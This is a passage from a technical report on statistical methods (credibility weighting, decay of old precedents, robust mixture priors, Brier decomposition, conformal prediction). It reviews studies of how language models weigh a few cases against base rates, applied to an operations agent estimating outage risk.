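These weights are low for such large counts because Jang estimates the variance within a city from how much its crash rate changes between quarters and software versions. That variance includes the effects of anything that influences many trips at once. If Austin's 74 crashes were independent, the standard error of its rate would be about 1.2 per million miles. The four observed rates have a standard deviation of about 3, which would suggest a weight above 0.8. Jang's method gives a credibility constant of about 56 million miles, but this is very uncertain because it is estimated from only four cities.

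### Old precedents

When a service's true rate drifts, a common way to discount old precedents is to multiply each case's weight by a fixed factor for each year of its age. With a factor of 0.5, changes made one, two and three years ago count as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 of a case, or 0.875 cases in total. The estimates are 5.9% in world A and 22.3% in world B if the most recent change caused the outage, and 4.4% and 7.5% if the oldest did.

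People often choose the factor by judgement. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (Morris, 2026) instead estimates it from data, along with the credibility weight and the benchmark that stands in for the base rate. The credibility weight follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, and it can depend on an account's size and other characteristics.

Morris tested the model on ten years of loss ratios (claims relative to premiums) from 96 US commercial car insurers, holding out 2006 and 2007. Standard credibility shrank the smallest insurers' records much too far. A regression of their actual results on the predictions had a slope of 4.0, compared with 1 for a calibrated method, meaning that their results differed about four times as much as predicted. The new model brought the slope to 1.0 and reduced prediction error across all insurers by 25% (90% interval: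 7% to 42%).

Much of the trouble with small insurers came from using one credibility constant, k, for all insurers. The pooled k was about 17,500, in units of premium, but separate estimates were 577 for small insurers and about 51,000 for large ones. A typical small insurer's record got a weight of 0.16 with the pooled k and 0.85 with the k for small insurers. An agent could make the same mistake by applying one k to services with very different amounts of traffic.

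The best decay factor also varied with size. It was 0.60 for small insurers, 0.84 for medium-sized ones and 0.13 for large ones, where a higher factor gives older years more weight. Large insurers' recent results were informative enough that older years added little, but averaging over several years helped for small and medium-sized insurers.

Discounting old cases reduces error from drift but increases error from chance, because it leaves less data. Morris improved the standard method one step at a time and brought its overall error within 2.5% of the new model's, but adding the recency weights made its predictions for small accounts worse. Estimating everything together also had no clear advantage on a second line of insurance, other liability, where all the methods performed about equally well. An agent with three precedents therefore has good reason to discount an old one only if it knows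 that something relevant has changed, or if records from many services show that rates drift.

A software update can also make a precedent obsolete at once, so gradually reducing the precedent's weight over time is a poor model of the change. Jang gives each version of Waymo's software its own effect on the crash rate. The version behind about 99% of the crash records has an effect of 1.81 on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies the rate by about six. Yet the forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver have medians between 0.68 and 1.18 crashes per million miles, far below the 2.9 to 10.2 in the four existing cities. The forecasts are probably this low because they leave out the effect of the current software. Even a careful measure of similarity between cities can't correct for a software mismatch that large.

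### Precedents found because they failed

Incident tickets record only failures. Even a search of the full change log may over-represent failures, because a failed change often has a longer description, a discussion and a post-mortem, and so matches more queries.

Suppose the tool finds every change that caused an outage but only one in ten that didn't. The odds of an outage among the retrieved changes are then

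true odds × (chance of retrieving an outage / chance of retrieving an uneventful change)

For an ordinary service with a true rate of 4%, the odds rise tenfold, from 0.042 to 0.42. This makes the service look more dangerous than it is, because 29% of the retrieved changes will have ended in outages.

Shrinkage can't correct this. The derivation of the credibility weight relied on luck averaging out to zero for each service, so that a longer record comes closer to the true rate. Here a longer record comes closer to 29%. On average, the estimate for this ordinary service is 4% plus Z times 25 percentage points, so the error disappears only if Z is zero, which means ignoring the precedents. Retrieving more cases raises Z, so the agent becomes more confident in the wrong figure.

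The solution is to recover the missing cases. Suppose the service has had 21 changes, and the tool returned the single outage and two of the 20 uneventful ones. Using the complete record lowers the estimate from 7.4% to 4.4% in world A and from 22.9% to 4.7% in world B, where most of the apparent danger came from the search leaving out uneventful changes.

If the agent can't get the complete record but knows how strongly the tool favours failures, it can account for that using Bayes' rule. Treating the three changes as a random sample of what the tool retrieves gives about 4.5% in world A and 6% in world B. If the agent doesn't know how the tool selects cases, the record could be consistent with almost any rate.

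### How clinical trials limit borrowing

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they supplement a small trial with data from earlier ones, especially for rare diseases and for children. The patients in the new trial are like the agent's own precedents, and the earlier trials are like the wider population. The statisticians have to give the earlier data enough weight to make use of it without letting it decide the result before the new trial starts.

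The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on these methods, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, in January 2026. It was still a draft in June, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026). The guidance warns that adult data, used without discounting, would often overwhelm the results of a trial in children, whatever those results were. It distinguishes static discounting, which borrows the same amount from the earlier data regardless of the new data, from dynamic discounting, which borrows less when the two disagree.

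A *power prior* discounts outside data by raising its likelihood to a fixed power between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, a power of 0.2 makes 50 outside cases count as 10, the same as giving each case a similarity weight of 0.2.

A *robust mixture prior* is dynamic. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, write it as

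ω × (informative prior) + (1 − ω) × (vague prior)

The informative prior comes from the outside data, and ω is its weight before the new data arrive. Bayes' rule then updates the weight:

new odds on the informative prior = old odds × (probability of the data under the informative prior / probability under the vague prior)

The informative prior loses weight if the new data would be surprising under it. The agent in the earlier example that didn't know whether it was in world A or world B was already using a mixture of this kind.

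To compare the two methods, suppose that in world B a sister service running the same code has had 2 outages in 50 changes. The mixture starts with an 80% weight on the two services having the same true rate and a 20% weight on the first service being an ordinary draw from world B.

| Outages in three changes | Ignoring the sister | Counting its cases in full | Power prior (0.2) | Robust mixture | Mixture's final weight on the sister |
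|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 79% |
| 1 | 22.9% | 5.6% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 89% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 7.4% | 16.8% | 23.9% | 55% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 9.3% | 23.6% | 61.6% | 7% |

Each outage raises the power prior's estimate by the same amount, while the mixture's estimate stays close to the sister's record at first and then moves sharply away from it. A single outage strengthens the case for using the sister's record, for the same reason that it earlier favoured world A over world B. With only three precedents, only an extreme record makes the mixture give the sister's record little weight.

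Larger samples reveal a conflict sooner. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) gives an example with a planned control group of 50. The mixture borrows most from the historical data if one to four members of the group show the finding in question, and begins to discount that data at seven.

Making the vague component vaguer can stop the mixture from reducing the weight on a precedent that conflicts with new results. A very vague prior spreads its probability so thinly that almost any particular result is improbable under it, so the informative prior fits better by comparison. In the example, suppose the vague component keeps its mean of 4% but has an effective sample size of only 0.01, which implies that nearly every service breaks either always or never. Two outages in three changes would then raise the weight on the sister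 to 98% instead of lowering it to 55%.

Ratta and colleagues show the same effect, known as Lindley's paradox, in a hypothetical trial with normally distributed outcomes. When the vague component had a practically unlimited variance, the weight on the historical data stayed at 1 however badly they conflicted with the new control group. The usual remedy is to give the vague component as much information as one observation, but the results then depend on where it is centred. Under extreme conflict, the chance of declaring an ineffective treatment successful also approaches 1. They propose choosing the vague component's starting weight and variance together, since a very wide component can work if that weight is large enough.

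This complicates the usual interpretation of the weight. The FDA describes it as the probability that a source applies, and *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) calls it the prior probability that the two effects are related. That interpretation makes sense if the vague component realistically describes what happens when the source doesn't apply, as the population of services does in the example. If the component is an arbitrarily wide curve, a weight of 80% doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the source applies. Choosing the weight from the data doesn't remove the problem either. *WOW* (2025) gives an example in which methods that do this still borrow too much when the sources conflict.

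Several of the FDA's recommendations would also suit an agent. Sponsors should set the rules for including sources before they search, explain any exclusions, and show that they didn't favour studies with good results. They should judge relevance by how recent the data are and how similar the patients, treatment and measurements are. They should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. The FDA adds that in some cases it helps to decide how much to borrow from earlier trials while still blinded to their results. An agent could assign its similarity weights from descriptions of past changes before it sees which ones caused outages. Otherwise it could easily find reasons why a change that failed was different from the one it is considering.

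Robust priors don't protect against biased retrieval and can make its effects worse. In a trial, investigators enrol new patients before anyone knows their outcomes, so it is reasonable to trust the new data when they conflict with the old. But if an agent's search favours failures, its precedents are less trustworthy than the base rate. A mixture prior responds only to the disagreement between the two, so it would lead the agent to abandon the base rate.

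## How language models weigh few cases against base rates

An agent built on a language model may read the 4% base rate and the three earlier changes and produce an estimate without applying the credibility formula. Its estimate then depends on how the model weighs the two kinds of evidence. Most tests of this are based on experiments that psychologists designed for people.

### What people do with the same evidence

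In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, participants judged how likely it was that a man drawn from a pool of engineers and lawyers was an engineer. When they had no description of his personality, they used the proportions in the pool. But when they read a description that gave no clue to his profession, they ignored those proportions and put the chance at about 50%, whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the pool. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*.

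People also tend to overlook sample size. The two psychologists told 95 students about a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because small samples vary more. Only 21 students chose the small hospital, and 53 thought the two would be about the same.

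In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky explained both errors by distinguishing the strength of evidence (how striking it is) from its weight (how much of it there is or how reliable it is). In one experiment, participants knew that a spinning coin landed on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. Each head multiplies the odds of a bias towards heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both make a heads bias 77% likely, but participants were much more confident after the first result. They relied mainly on the proportion of heads, which made them overconfident after small, lopsided samples and underconfident after large, fairly even ones.

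One outage in three changes is a high rate, but three changes are too few to give it much weight. In world A, it justifies an estimate of 7.4%, close to the 7.7% justified by 24 outages in 300 changes. Someone who compared only the observed rates, 33% and 8%, would think the first service about four times as risky as the second.

But people don't always neglect base rates. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) reanalyse a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which 294 participants were told that one of two hospital colleagues, a man and a woman, had performed surgery, and then judged which was a doctor and which a nurse. The participants' answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own estimates of the base rates and of how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. A model trained on human writing could therefore have learned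 either to neglect base rates or to use them.

### Three faults behind a wrong estimate

A model can go wrong in at least three ways. It can start from a wrong prior, such as a base rate far from the true one. It can give the precedents too much or too little weight. And if it keeps notes between tasks, it can store an outcome as a rule, such as "changes to this service cause outages", without recording how few cases support it.

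A single answer can't show which fault caused it. Suppose an agent in world A estimates 22.9% after one outage in three changes, when it should say 7.4%. It may have combined the correct base rate with world B's weight, or the correct weight with an assumed base rate of 21.5%. Its answers to other records would tell these apart:

| The service's record | Correct estimate in world A | Wrong prior | Wrong weight |
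|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier changes | 4.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| No outages in three changes | 3.5% | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| One outage in three changes | 7.4% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Ten outages in 30 changes | 20.6% | 28.2% | 31.8% |

When there are no precedents, only the wrong prior causes an error. After three uneventful changes, the wrong prior makes the estimate far too high, and the wrong weight makes it too low. To tell these errors apart, an experiment therefore has to vary the record of precedents, and ideally include a case with none.

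The effect of a stored rule is harder to quantify. At the least, an agent that reads both the change log and a note about the same outage may count that outage twice, which would raise its estimate from 7.4% to 10.8% in world A and from 22.9% to 36.5% in world B. If it takes the note as settled fact, the error could be much larger. To detect this fault, an experiment needs one session that writes a note and another that reads it.

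### Where models start from

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on coin flips. They gave each model an unfinished sentence about a coin that had landed and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word, rather than asking the model for an estimate.

With no examples in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Adding a sentence that gave the coin's actual rate of heads had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. Listing actual flips had more effect. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 didn't close the gap completely. Larger models did no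 better, in a family that ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. An agent built on such a model might adjust its estimate in response to the three listed changes but hardly at all in response to a sentence that gives the base rate as 4%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors. Their data also suggest that the models weight evidence wrongly. In one test, the researchers showed the models 100 flips of a coin that switched halfway from 75% heads to 25%. They then fitted a version of Bayes' rule that multiplies all earlier counts by a factor γ at each new flip. The best value of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for that of Mistral-7B. Under this rule, even an endless record counts as at most 1/(1 − γ) flips, or about 1.4 for Gemma and 11 for Mistral.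 For Gemma, the latest flip got nearly 70% of the weight. Some discounting of old flips is sensible when a coin changes, but 1.4 flips are too few to tell a 75% coin from a 25% one with any confidence.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis et al., 2025) compared the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with a Bayesian prediction and with the raw frequency in the examples. The models were closer to the Bayesian prediction, especially when they had seen few examples. They gave some probability to outcomes they hadn't seen, while the raw frequency gives those outcomes none. However, their predictions changed with the order of the examples, which shouldn't matter for independent trials. The Bayesian prediction also started from a weak prior, so the test doesn't show whether the models could maintain a strong one, like world A's 23 imagined changes.

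*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B with a formula that adds separate terms for the prior and the evidence on a log-odds scale. In the fitted formula, the evidence term grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the hundredth example adds less than the tenth. Under Bayes' rule, independent examples of equal strength would each add the same amount.

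These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the experiments measured next-word probabilities. A current agent that reasons in writing before it answers could behave quite differently. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, in a game with a known Bayesian answer.

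In the game, the model has to judge whether chips are coming from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. Part of its evidence is another participant's report of a chip's colour. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and must state how reliable it thinks the participant is. Suppose the urns are equally likely and 70% of the chips in each have that urn's main colour. A report of a red chip should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. A model that assumes the reports are always true would answer 70%, and one that assumes they are true half the time would stay at 50%.

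The models differed greatly in how they treated a source with no track record. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a report in 1,320 sessions, and its average estimate of reliability was around 90%. The larger of two GPT-5.6 models ignored the report in 33% to 39% of sessions and trusted it completely in most of the others. In every configuration, hardly any answers fell between 50% and 60%. Ignoring a source therefore looks like a separate decision rather than a stronger form of mild distrust.

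The study's main finding is that irrelevant descriptions of the participant influenced this decision. At its high reasoning setting, the smaller GPT-5.6 model ignored 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white, although the evidence was the same.

In a longer version of the game, the model was told after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true, and received a score for its reliability estimate. The smaller GPT-5.6 model's estimate rose from 51% to 76%, against a true reliability of 80%. Bayes' rule would give about 75% after eleven rounds, starting from a prior equivalent to having seen one true report and one false one. The model seems to have given the evidence about the right weight for a prior that weak.

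### Whether the number of cases matters

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked twelve models questions from classic human experiments, 100 times each. Three questions tested whether the models took sample size into account. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always answered all three correctly. GPT-4 was always right on two and always wrong on the other. Llama 3 70B was always right on one, usually right on another and always wrong on the third. On a base-rate question from a 1973 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, GPT-4 was always right and Claude 3 Opus was never right.

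These results don't show a general tendency to use or neglect sample size, because some models were always right on one question and always wrong on a similar one. The questions are also well known, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Results changed quickly from one generation to the next. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten questions about beliefs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for all ten. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that agents run on now.

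A forecasting task in the same study measures weight more directly. The model receives a chart of at least 40 past values of a random series whose long-run average is zero. The best forecast of the next value is the latest value multiplied by a constant, ρ, between 0 and 1. Here ρ corresponds to the credibility weight Z, and the long-run average is the base rate.

Bini and colleagues generated 600 such series and worked out the ρ that each model's forecasts implied. The implied ρ was close to the true value for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the latest value too much weight, as people do, especially when the true ρ was low. The three larger models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling these larger models more about the process behind the series also made their one-step forecasts more biased.

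Vitali and Banaji gave the doctor and nurse task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that both gave answers close to Bayes' rule. But the task was a weak test of how models use base rates. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly 0%, so the person who performed it had to be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The test also takes the model's own prior as given, so it can't detect a wrong one.

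The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, it answered the main question with 100% in all 210 sessions. When it estimated the base rate first, its median answer was 95%.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment with coin-toss bets, in which people could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version, most people rejected a bet unless the possible gain was much larger than the loss. In the other, most accepted even a bet with equal gains and losses. For each result, they changed only the number of participants, which was either 43 or 10,583. The models then had to accept or reject the same bets themselves, in 800 separate sessions.

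Both models copied the behaviour they had read about, and did so about as much when the sample was 43 people as when it was 10,583 (p = 0.75 for a difference). For example, after the cautious version, Qwen2.5-72B's choices implied that it weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains with either sample size.

Whether this is a serious error depends on how much groups differ. With world A's credibility constant of 23, a sample of 43 should get a weight of 65% and a sample of 10,583 nearly 100%. With world B's constant of 1.67, even a sample of 43 should get 96%, so treating the two samples almost alike would be reasonable. The models also had to state their own preferences, for which there is no correct weight, so the experiment can detect insensitivity to sample size but can't measure how far the weights were off. A sharper test would compare samples of three and 300 cases and have the models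 estimate a probability.

Researchers have also tried to correct such errors through the prompt, with little success. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors, the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs rose by only about 3 percentage points. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave debiasing instructions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and accuracy on judgement questions fell by 4.4%. That score combines base-rate questions with questions about three other kinds of bias, so it doesn't show how accuracy on base-rate questions changed.

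In the urn game, Arnold and colleagues warned the smaller GPT-5.6 model that the participant's reports were not always accurate. Where the model still used the reports, its estimate of their reliability fell only from 83% to 77%. But the share of reports it ignored rose from 13% to 37% for participants described as white and from 34% to 72% for those described as Black. A general warning to be careful could similarly make an operations agent disregard its precedents when it should only give them less weight.

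### When a chance failure becomes a lesson

Many agents write notes after a task and read them before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether these notes let chance outcomes influence later decisions. The study ran in October 2026 on eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

It used 256 invented scenarios. In each, an agent has a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that do the same job at the same cost. A log shows how often each tool succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Each test then had three steps:

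1. A script produced a previous run, in which an agent used one of the tools and the tool either worked or failed with a temporary error. The experimenter assigned the outcome, so it had nothing to do with the quality of the agent's choice.
2. A model read this run and wrote a lesson from it. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones.
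3. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then named the tool it would use first in the next run.

The memory item could be the lesson from that run, a lesson from a run with the opposite outcome, a true but irrelevant note, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool.

One more failure should barely change an estimate based on such a long log. In a sample prompt, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. The better tool would have to fail 95 times in a row before its success rate dropped below the worse tool's.

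After one chance failure of the better tool, models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs if they had read the lesson from the failure, but in 0.4% if they had read either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. The lesson from the failure had this effect only after a recent failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models that read the same lesson chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs.

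The error appeared when a model had turned the failure into a lesson. A wrong prior can't explain this, because every model had the base rates from the log. A general tendency to overreact to one failure can't explain it either, because the models with the irrelevant note had the same information about the failure and almost always kept the better tool. The design can't show which part of the lesson caused the error, since a lesson gives advice but also mentions the failure a second time. Nakayashiki suggests testing a note that records the failure as a plain fact. The study could also miss smaller weighting errors. In the sample prompt, a model could lower its estimate for the better tool from 84% to 70% after one failure and still choose it.

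In half of the scenarios, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events. In those scenarios, the lesson raised the share of worse choices by 4.2 percentage points, after subtracting its effect when the previous run had succeeded. The increase was 18.1 points in the other half, where the log contained nothing about independence.

Not all of those 18.1 points are clear mistakes, because a recent failure can be a sign that something is still broken. With the figures in the sample prompt, switching makes sense if the better tool has more than a 28% chance of still being down. However, the prompt described both tools as operational, and the lesson contained no new evidence of a fault.

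Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models chose it for the next run 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Failures may have had more effect because ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs is to work out why the run failed and to prefer concrete recovery procedures. This presupposes that something needs fixing, even when the agent made the right choice and was unlucky. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation.

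The lessons the models wrote show how the error can arise. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that the agent should immediately try the other backup tool in the same run. A later session applied this advice to its first choice in a new run and switched to the worse tool. Grok 4.7 wrote, "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check", and its next session also switched to the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and included both tools' success rates and the number of runs behind them. Its next session kept the better tool.

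### Differences between models and partial remedies

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added three sentences that asked the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other replaced ReasoningBank's two instructions with a single neutral one and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

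| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson that judges the decision | Lesson from the neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
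| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The neutral instruction did better on average, but neither change worked for every model, and neither had much effect on Mistral Large 4. Three models made no such errors even with the standard lesson. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study can't show whether these three wrote better lessons or were better at disregarding bad ones.

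With either remedy, a model that has learned to dismiss single failures might also dismiss one that shows a tool has broken. The study didn't measure this risk, because every failure in it happened by chance.

A test with planted instructions would have missed the problem in some models. Kimi K3 never followed the planted instruction to use the worse tool in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 followed it four times. But both chose the worse tool in more than a tenth of runs after reading a lesson they had drawn from a failure.

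Nakayashiki tested one lesson, read once, and didn't estimate how often real agents face such a choice. An agent that accumulates hundreds of lessons could do better or worse. The operations agent could easily write a similar lesson after the one outage, such as a warning to avoid changing this service. If it recorded "one outage in three changes" instead, a later session could apply the credibility formula and add each new change to the count, which a bare warning wouldn't allow. Nakayashiki didn't test this kind of note.

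## Testing calibration when evidence is thin

An agent that states a 4% outage risk for every change is calibrated across all services, but not within groups of services that have the same record. In world A, services with one outage in three changes have an average true rate of 7.4%, nearly twice what the agent states, and services with no outages in three changes average 3.5%. An agent that relies only on the precedents states 33% after one outage in three changes, 4.5 times the average true rate for those services.

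Language models differ widely in how they weigh a few cases, so an overseer can't assume that an agent avoids these errors. An overall calibration check can also miss them. Suppose an agent in world A always states the service's own outage frequency, and 95% of the changes it handles are to services with 300 earlier changes, while 5% are to services with three. The average gap between the stated probability and the true rate of services with the same record is about half a percentage point across all changes, which looks excellent, but it is 6.3 points for the services with three earlier changes.

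To fix this, the overseer has to group cases by both the number of precedents and the number of outages among them, then score the agent separately on each group. Grouping by the number of precedents alone isn't enough. If risk doesn't depend on how often a service changes, services with exactly three earlier changes still have an average true rate of 4%, so the agent that always states 4% passes again.

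Each of these finer groups, or strata, needs enough cases of its own. In a stratum of 100 cases with a true rate p, the observed outage frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 2.6 percentage points when p is 7.4%. That is precise enough to rule out 33% but not 4%, which is only 1.3 standard errors away. An overseer would need about 320 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate isn't 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. Only about one in ten services with three earlier changes has had exactly one outage, so collecting 320 cases would take about 3,100 services with three earlier changes. In world B, where the true rate for this record is 22.9%, about 25 cases from 500 services would be enough.

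Merging strata reduces the data needed but lets opposite errors cancel. For example, with three earlier changes per service, the agent that relies only on precedents estimates 0% for most services and 33% or more for the others, but its estimates average exactly 4%.

### Splitting the Brier score

A standard formula separates calibration from the ability to tell cases apart:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

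The overseer first groups the cases by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outage rate in each group, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's outage rate and the overall rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the score from always stating the base rate. That score is 0.0384 in both worlds.

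The table gives the expected values when every service has three earlier changes:

| What the agent states | World | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% every time | A | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 |
| Frequency in the precedents | A | 0.0109 | 0.0002 | 0.0491 |
| Credibility estimate | A | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0382 |
| 4% every time | B | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 |
| Frequency in the precedents | B | 0.0029 | 0.0093 | 0.0320 |
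| Credibility estimate | B | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.0291 |

The precedents alone have the same resolution as the credibility estimate, because both sort the services into the same four groups. They differ only in the number given to each group, which an agent could correct by replacing 33% with 7.4% or 22.9%. Changing the number wouldn't fix a forecast of 4% for every service, because that forecast puts all services in one group.

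The agent that always states 4% has perfect reliability only because the formula groups cases by stated probability. If the overseer groups them by the service's record instead, the missing resolution shows up as a calibration error of 0.0002 in world A and 0.0093 in world B.

Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. In a group of 100 cases with a true rate of 7.4%, a perfectly calibrated agent would have an average measured reliability of 0.0007, because the observed frequency varies by chance. That is more than three times the resolution available from three precedents in world A.

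### Intervals from past errors

An agent can also report a range of outcomes, which the overseer can check by counting how often the actual outcome falls inside. *Conformal prediction* builds such ranges from past errors without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain the method for models that stand in for costly engineering simulations. An operations agent could use it to predict how many minutes a change will take:

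1. Collect n past changes that played no part in building the predictor, with their predicted and actual durations. These are the calibration cases.
2. Sort the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% interval, multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up, and take the error with that rank.
4. Add this error to the prediction for the new change to get the top of the interval, and subtract it to get the bottom.

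If the new change is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a combined ranking. If there are no ties, the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is therefore k/(n + 1). For 90% coverage with nine cases, the method uses the largest error, which gives a chance of 9/10. With eight cases, even the largest error gives only 8/9, so the interval must be infinitely wide to guarantee 90%.

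*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that, in general, the error rates available with n cases come in steps of 1/(n + 1). A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 cases, and three precedents can support an interval of at most 75%.

Conformal prediction is less useful for a rare yes-or-no outcome. It then gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a range, and a set containing only "no outage" would be right for 96% of changes. Always giving that set would exceed the 90% target but miss every outage.

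The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the agent might have drawn. Coverage is the share of future outcomes that the intervals from any one set contain, and it follows a beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. With nine calibration cases, the mean is 90%, but coverage has a 13% chance of being below 80%. With 100 cases, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that about 46% of predictors cover less than 90% of outcomes and about 10% cover less than 86%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) considers 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes. Coverage is then usually between 88% and 92%.

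Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose choosing the rank so that coverage exceeds a minimum with a stated confidence. Reaching at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires 29 or more cases. With three precedents, an agent could promise at most 37% coverage at that confidence, which is too low to be very useful.

### Coverage for one group

An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose nine in ten changes are to sturdy services and the rest are to fragile ones. If the intervals contain the outcome for 94% of changes to sturdy services but only 54% of changes to fragile ones, overall coverage is still 90%.

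Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, measured such differences in a survey of 4,591 Americans. For each person, they predicted a set of possible answers to a five-point question about the expected impact of AI. The set should contain the person's actual answer 90% of the time. They divided respondents into 12 groups by race and education and repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data.

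The best model's overall coverage was 90.5%, but the best- and worst-covered groups in a split differed by 13.5 percentage points on average. Much of that gap is probably chance, because the smallest group had only about 32 test cases per split, which gives a coverage of 90% a standard error of about 5 points. Averaging each group's coverage over all 100 splits reduced the gap to 5.6 points, between 86.7% for Black college graduates and 92.3% for the group labelled Asian or other with some college education.

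Calibrating each group on its own cases widened the average gap in the survey to 14.7 points and made the prediction sets slightly larger. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, in theory gives each group its own 90% guarantee. But a group with 32 calibration cases uses the 30th-smallest error score as its threshold, so the result depends heavily on a few extreme cases. Among Black college graduates, with 45 calibration cases, coverage rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, but the sets grew by 0.44 answers on average.

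### Pooling small groups

Rafe and Das also tried moving each group's threshold towards the overall one, giving the group's own value a weight of n/(n + 50). This is the credibility formula with k set to 50, and the weights ranged from 0.39 to 0.88. The gap fell to 13.3 points and the sets grew much less. Shrinkage prevented most of the harm from separate calibration but was hardly better than using one threshold for everyone.

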